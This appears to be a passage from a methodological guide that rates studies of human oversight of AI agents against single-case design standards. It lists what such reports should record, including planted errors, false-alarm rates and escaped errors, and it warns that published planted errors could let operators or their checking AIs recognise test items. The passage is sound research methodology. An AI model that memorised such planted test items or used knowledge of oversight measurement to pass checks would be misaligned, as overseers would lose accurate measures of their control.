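| **Overall** | **Top rating, if the extra hour counts as part of the aid** | **Does not meet the standards** |

The stronger study could fail outright under the handbook because of the extra hour, since session length may not change with the condition unless the change is part of the intervention. The researcher should therefore define the aid from the beginning as both a written reason and the time it takes.

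Fay and Gus's study fails three requirements, and the team could easily fix two of them. With a third operator, overlapping baselines and a few more days, the design could qualify for the top rating, but the approval rate would still not measure control. If the team claimed only that the pause reduces approvals, the measure would match the claim and a reviewer might accept it. Readers could still mistake the result for evidence of better oversight.

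The reversal study should reach level 1 on the RoBiNT scale. It would probably score about 12 of the 14 points for soundness, losing two because nobody can hide the text box from the people running the sessions. It would also lose points for replication because it has only one operator. Fay and Gus's study could reach level 3 at best. Either team could complete every item of SCRIBE.

### What a report on AI oversight should add

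The standards don't cover several facts that readers need in order to interpret an oversight study.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions, tools and approval settings, with the date of every change | An update can raise or lower the score without any change in the operator |
| Number of outputs per session and number of planted errors | People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a result at one in ten may not hold at one in 500 |
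| Types of planted error, how the researcher made them, and how often people caught each type in a trial run | Gains are comparable only between errors of similar difficulty |
| False-alarm rate in every phase | More catches may only mean that the operator objects more often |
| The AI's own errors, as far as anyone found them, in every phase | They show whether the planted errors resemble the real ones |
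| How long the operator had used AI before the study | A newcomer and someone with two years' experience have different baselines |
| What the operator knew about the planted errors, and whether they could use a second AI to check | Either could account for a high score |
| Planted errors that escaped, and real errors that got through | They are the harm done during the study |

Most of these facts fit under existing SCRIBE headings. The model version belongs under equipment, updates under changes of procedure, and escaped errors under adverse events. The 24-day study could report a planting rate of one in ten and a false-alarm rate near 5%. Fay and Gus's team couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate even afterwards, because nobody established which of the agent's requests were sound.

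Published raw data are more useful if they list every planted error with its type, its position in the session and whether the operator caught it, along with every false alarm. A daily total of 12 errors caught out of 20 doesn't show whether the eight missed errors were of the same kind. The researcher should release the errors themselves only to other researchers who ask, because operators in later studies, or the AI systems they use to check their work, might otherwise recognise them.
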